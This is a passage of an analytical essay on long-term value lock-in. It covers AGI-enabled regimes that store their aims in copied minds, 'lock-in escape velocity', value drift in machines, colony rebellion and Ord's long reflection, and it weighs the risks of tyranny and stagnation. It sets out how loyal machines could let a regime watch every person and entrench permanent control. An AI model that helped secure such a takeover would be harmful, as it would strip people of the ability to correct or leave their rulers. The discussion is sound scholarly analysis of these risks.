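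Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean machines that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. A government with such machines could store its aims in whole minds as well as in written laws. It could start a fresh copy of a stored mind and ask it about each new problem, whereas nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of cloning. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution. The government could also keep copies of the mind in many places and compare them to correct errors, as Shulman suggested for space probes.

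Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, evidently because most dictators lose power for other reasons. A reader on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, quotes him as saying that immortality "seems far from sufficient" to produce stable values or a takeover.

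A government with loyal machines and no foreign rivals would be less threatened by coups and invasions. It wouldn't need human soldiers who might change sides, and it could assign a machine to watch every person. It might not need to watch them, because, as Forethought points out, rulers could design future citizens to approve of the regime.

A government wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a regime that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Seventeen periods cover more than a million years. If each had a 95 per cent chance of success, the regime would have about a 42 per cent chance of lasting that long. If every period were only ten years long, the regime would have to succeed 100,000 times in a row, which is practically impossible with the same chance each time.

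#### Drift and distant colonies

Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every way a machine's values might drift. A machine has to keep learning to do its job, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, new knowledge could change them. They suggest resetting machines often, or letting many copies vote. Voting would correct random errors, but it wouldn't help if one argument could mislead every copy.

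A government that feared this could forbid its machines to consider the argument, or even halt philosophy and technology altogether. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while completely stagnant. Their case is weaker for a civilisation that wants to keep learning without changing its values. They also worry that a hacker could do more damage where power is centralised.

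Distance adds another problem, since a government can't quickly put down a rebellion 1,000 light years away. Bostrom proposes to send only colonists who want to obey the basic laws and to pass on this desire. He would also make the checks stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of rebellion fell towards zero.

The risk of each colony rebelling would have to fall fast. Suppose the first colony has a 1 per cent chance of rebelling, and the number of new colonies doubles each generation. If the risk per colony halves each generation, the expected number of rebellions stays at 0.01 per generation, so one will happen eventually. If the risk instead falls to a quarter of its previous level each generation, the expected total over all future generations is only 0.02.

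#### Will anything ever settle?

Several people doubt that values will ever become so fixed. Hanson disputed the idea in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill had compared society to molten glass that is easy to shape now but may later set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes this view as contentious. Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his own case that this may be the most important century in history, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes).

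MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't mean change will continue for ever, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably and then settles in a slot. Finnveden and colleagues add that if a society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will eventually enter one. Even a chance of 1 in 1,000 per century would make this 99.995 per cent likely within a million years. But the argument works only if a society can never leave the stable state. If the chance of leaving were also 1 in 1,000 per century, a society would spend about half its time outside it.

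### What control would cost

The most obvious danger is tyranny. Today people can sometimes flee a cruel state, and other countries may defeat it or show its citizens that life could be better. None of this would be possible under a world dictatorship, because there would be no other countries. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that such a state could also stagnate without being overtaken. Its leaders might prefer to stagnate, since the rule "Avoid all change" is easier to follow than a rule to avoid only the changes that threaten them.

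Stagnation could happen under well-meaning rulers too. Hanson worries that a world government would "rot". Organisms age, and software, legal systems and firms also seem to get worse with time. A new firm can replace a failing one, but nothing could replace a failing world government. The cultural drift he fears would also be harder to correct if the whole world shared one culture, because there would be no healthier culture to copy or to replace it.

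Bostrom accepts that a singleton concentrates risk in one system, but suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it and let them succeed or fail under rules that stopped them from destroying each other. Someone would still have to choose the rules and decide what counted as failure.

A singleton would remove the outside pressure to compete, but it would not make anyone wise. The tax that protects people who love life could just as easily protect a cruel religion. Its rulers would have no special insight into moral truth, and they might be less able than most people to find it. Forethought notes that moral progress often depends on having to answer critics, which a dictator can avoid, and that the people most likely to seize total power are unusually likely to be sadists or psychopaths. A sole ruler would also not need to offer anyone a moral trade.

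A singleton would lose some useful outside pressures. Kant expected states to accept law because war was exhausting them, but a singleton would have no wars with equals to learn from.

Even a well-meaning singleton could make a mistake permanent. If people in 1800 had been able to design their descendants' values, they might have produced generations who saw nothing wrong with slavery. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones see things differently. If moral progress works the same way, people who lived for ever or chose their children's opinions could end it.

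Finnveden and colleagues treat alien civilisations as the main exception to their argument, because aliens could already be more powerful at first contact. A singleton that had limited its own growth for the sake of a good life might then face a civilisation that had spent a million years expanding. Their technology might be equal, if both had discovered everything useful, but the singleton might have far fewer stars. It could protect itself by expanding and arming in advance, but would then give up some of the freedom from competition that it existed to provide. Assadi notes that the same problem arises whenever two civilisations meet.

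### Keeping options open

Some proposals try to prevent the worst outcomes without deciding what the future should contain. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except through processes that people endorse, such as votes or moral reflection. It might permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilisation, for example, and leave everything else open.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "long reflection" in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. It would then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to discuss what to do with the universe before doing anything irreversible.

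In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the long reflection as one possible version of "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks a viatopia would probably have very little risk of catastrophe, many flourishing moral views, many possible futures still open and careful ways of making major decisions. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, he argued against aiming at any particular utopia, because nobody knows enough about the best future and committing to today's guesses would lock in their errors.

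Hanson argued against the long reflection in 2021, saying that ordinary changes in customs and technology often add up, within a few decades, to something extremely hard to reverse. To prevent such changes for centuries, a world government would have to interfere in people's lives far more than it would to prevent a nuclear war. Supporters could reply that they need to block only a few steps, such as seizing other galaxies or redesigning human values. That would still require good enforcement, because a 1,000-year pause would have at least an even chance of holding only if the risk of someone breaking it stayed below about 0.07 per cent a year.

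Those enforcing the pause might also refuse to give up their power. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open, so a treaty could lapse after 50 years unless its members renewed it. But a regime heading for escape velocity also starts with temporary power, and 50 years might be long enough for it to ensure that members voted to renew.

Another difficulty with viatopia is that one group's options can conflict with another's. If a religious community is free to settle a distant galaxy, everyone else loses the chance to decide together what should happen there. Preserving that chance requires keeping the community at home, so somebody has to be able to stop its ships.
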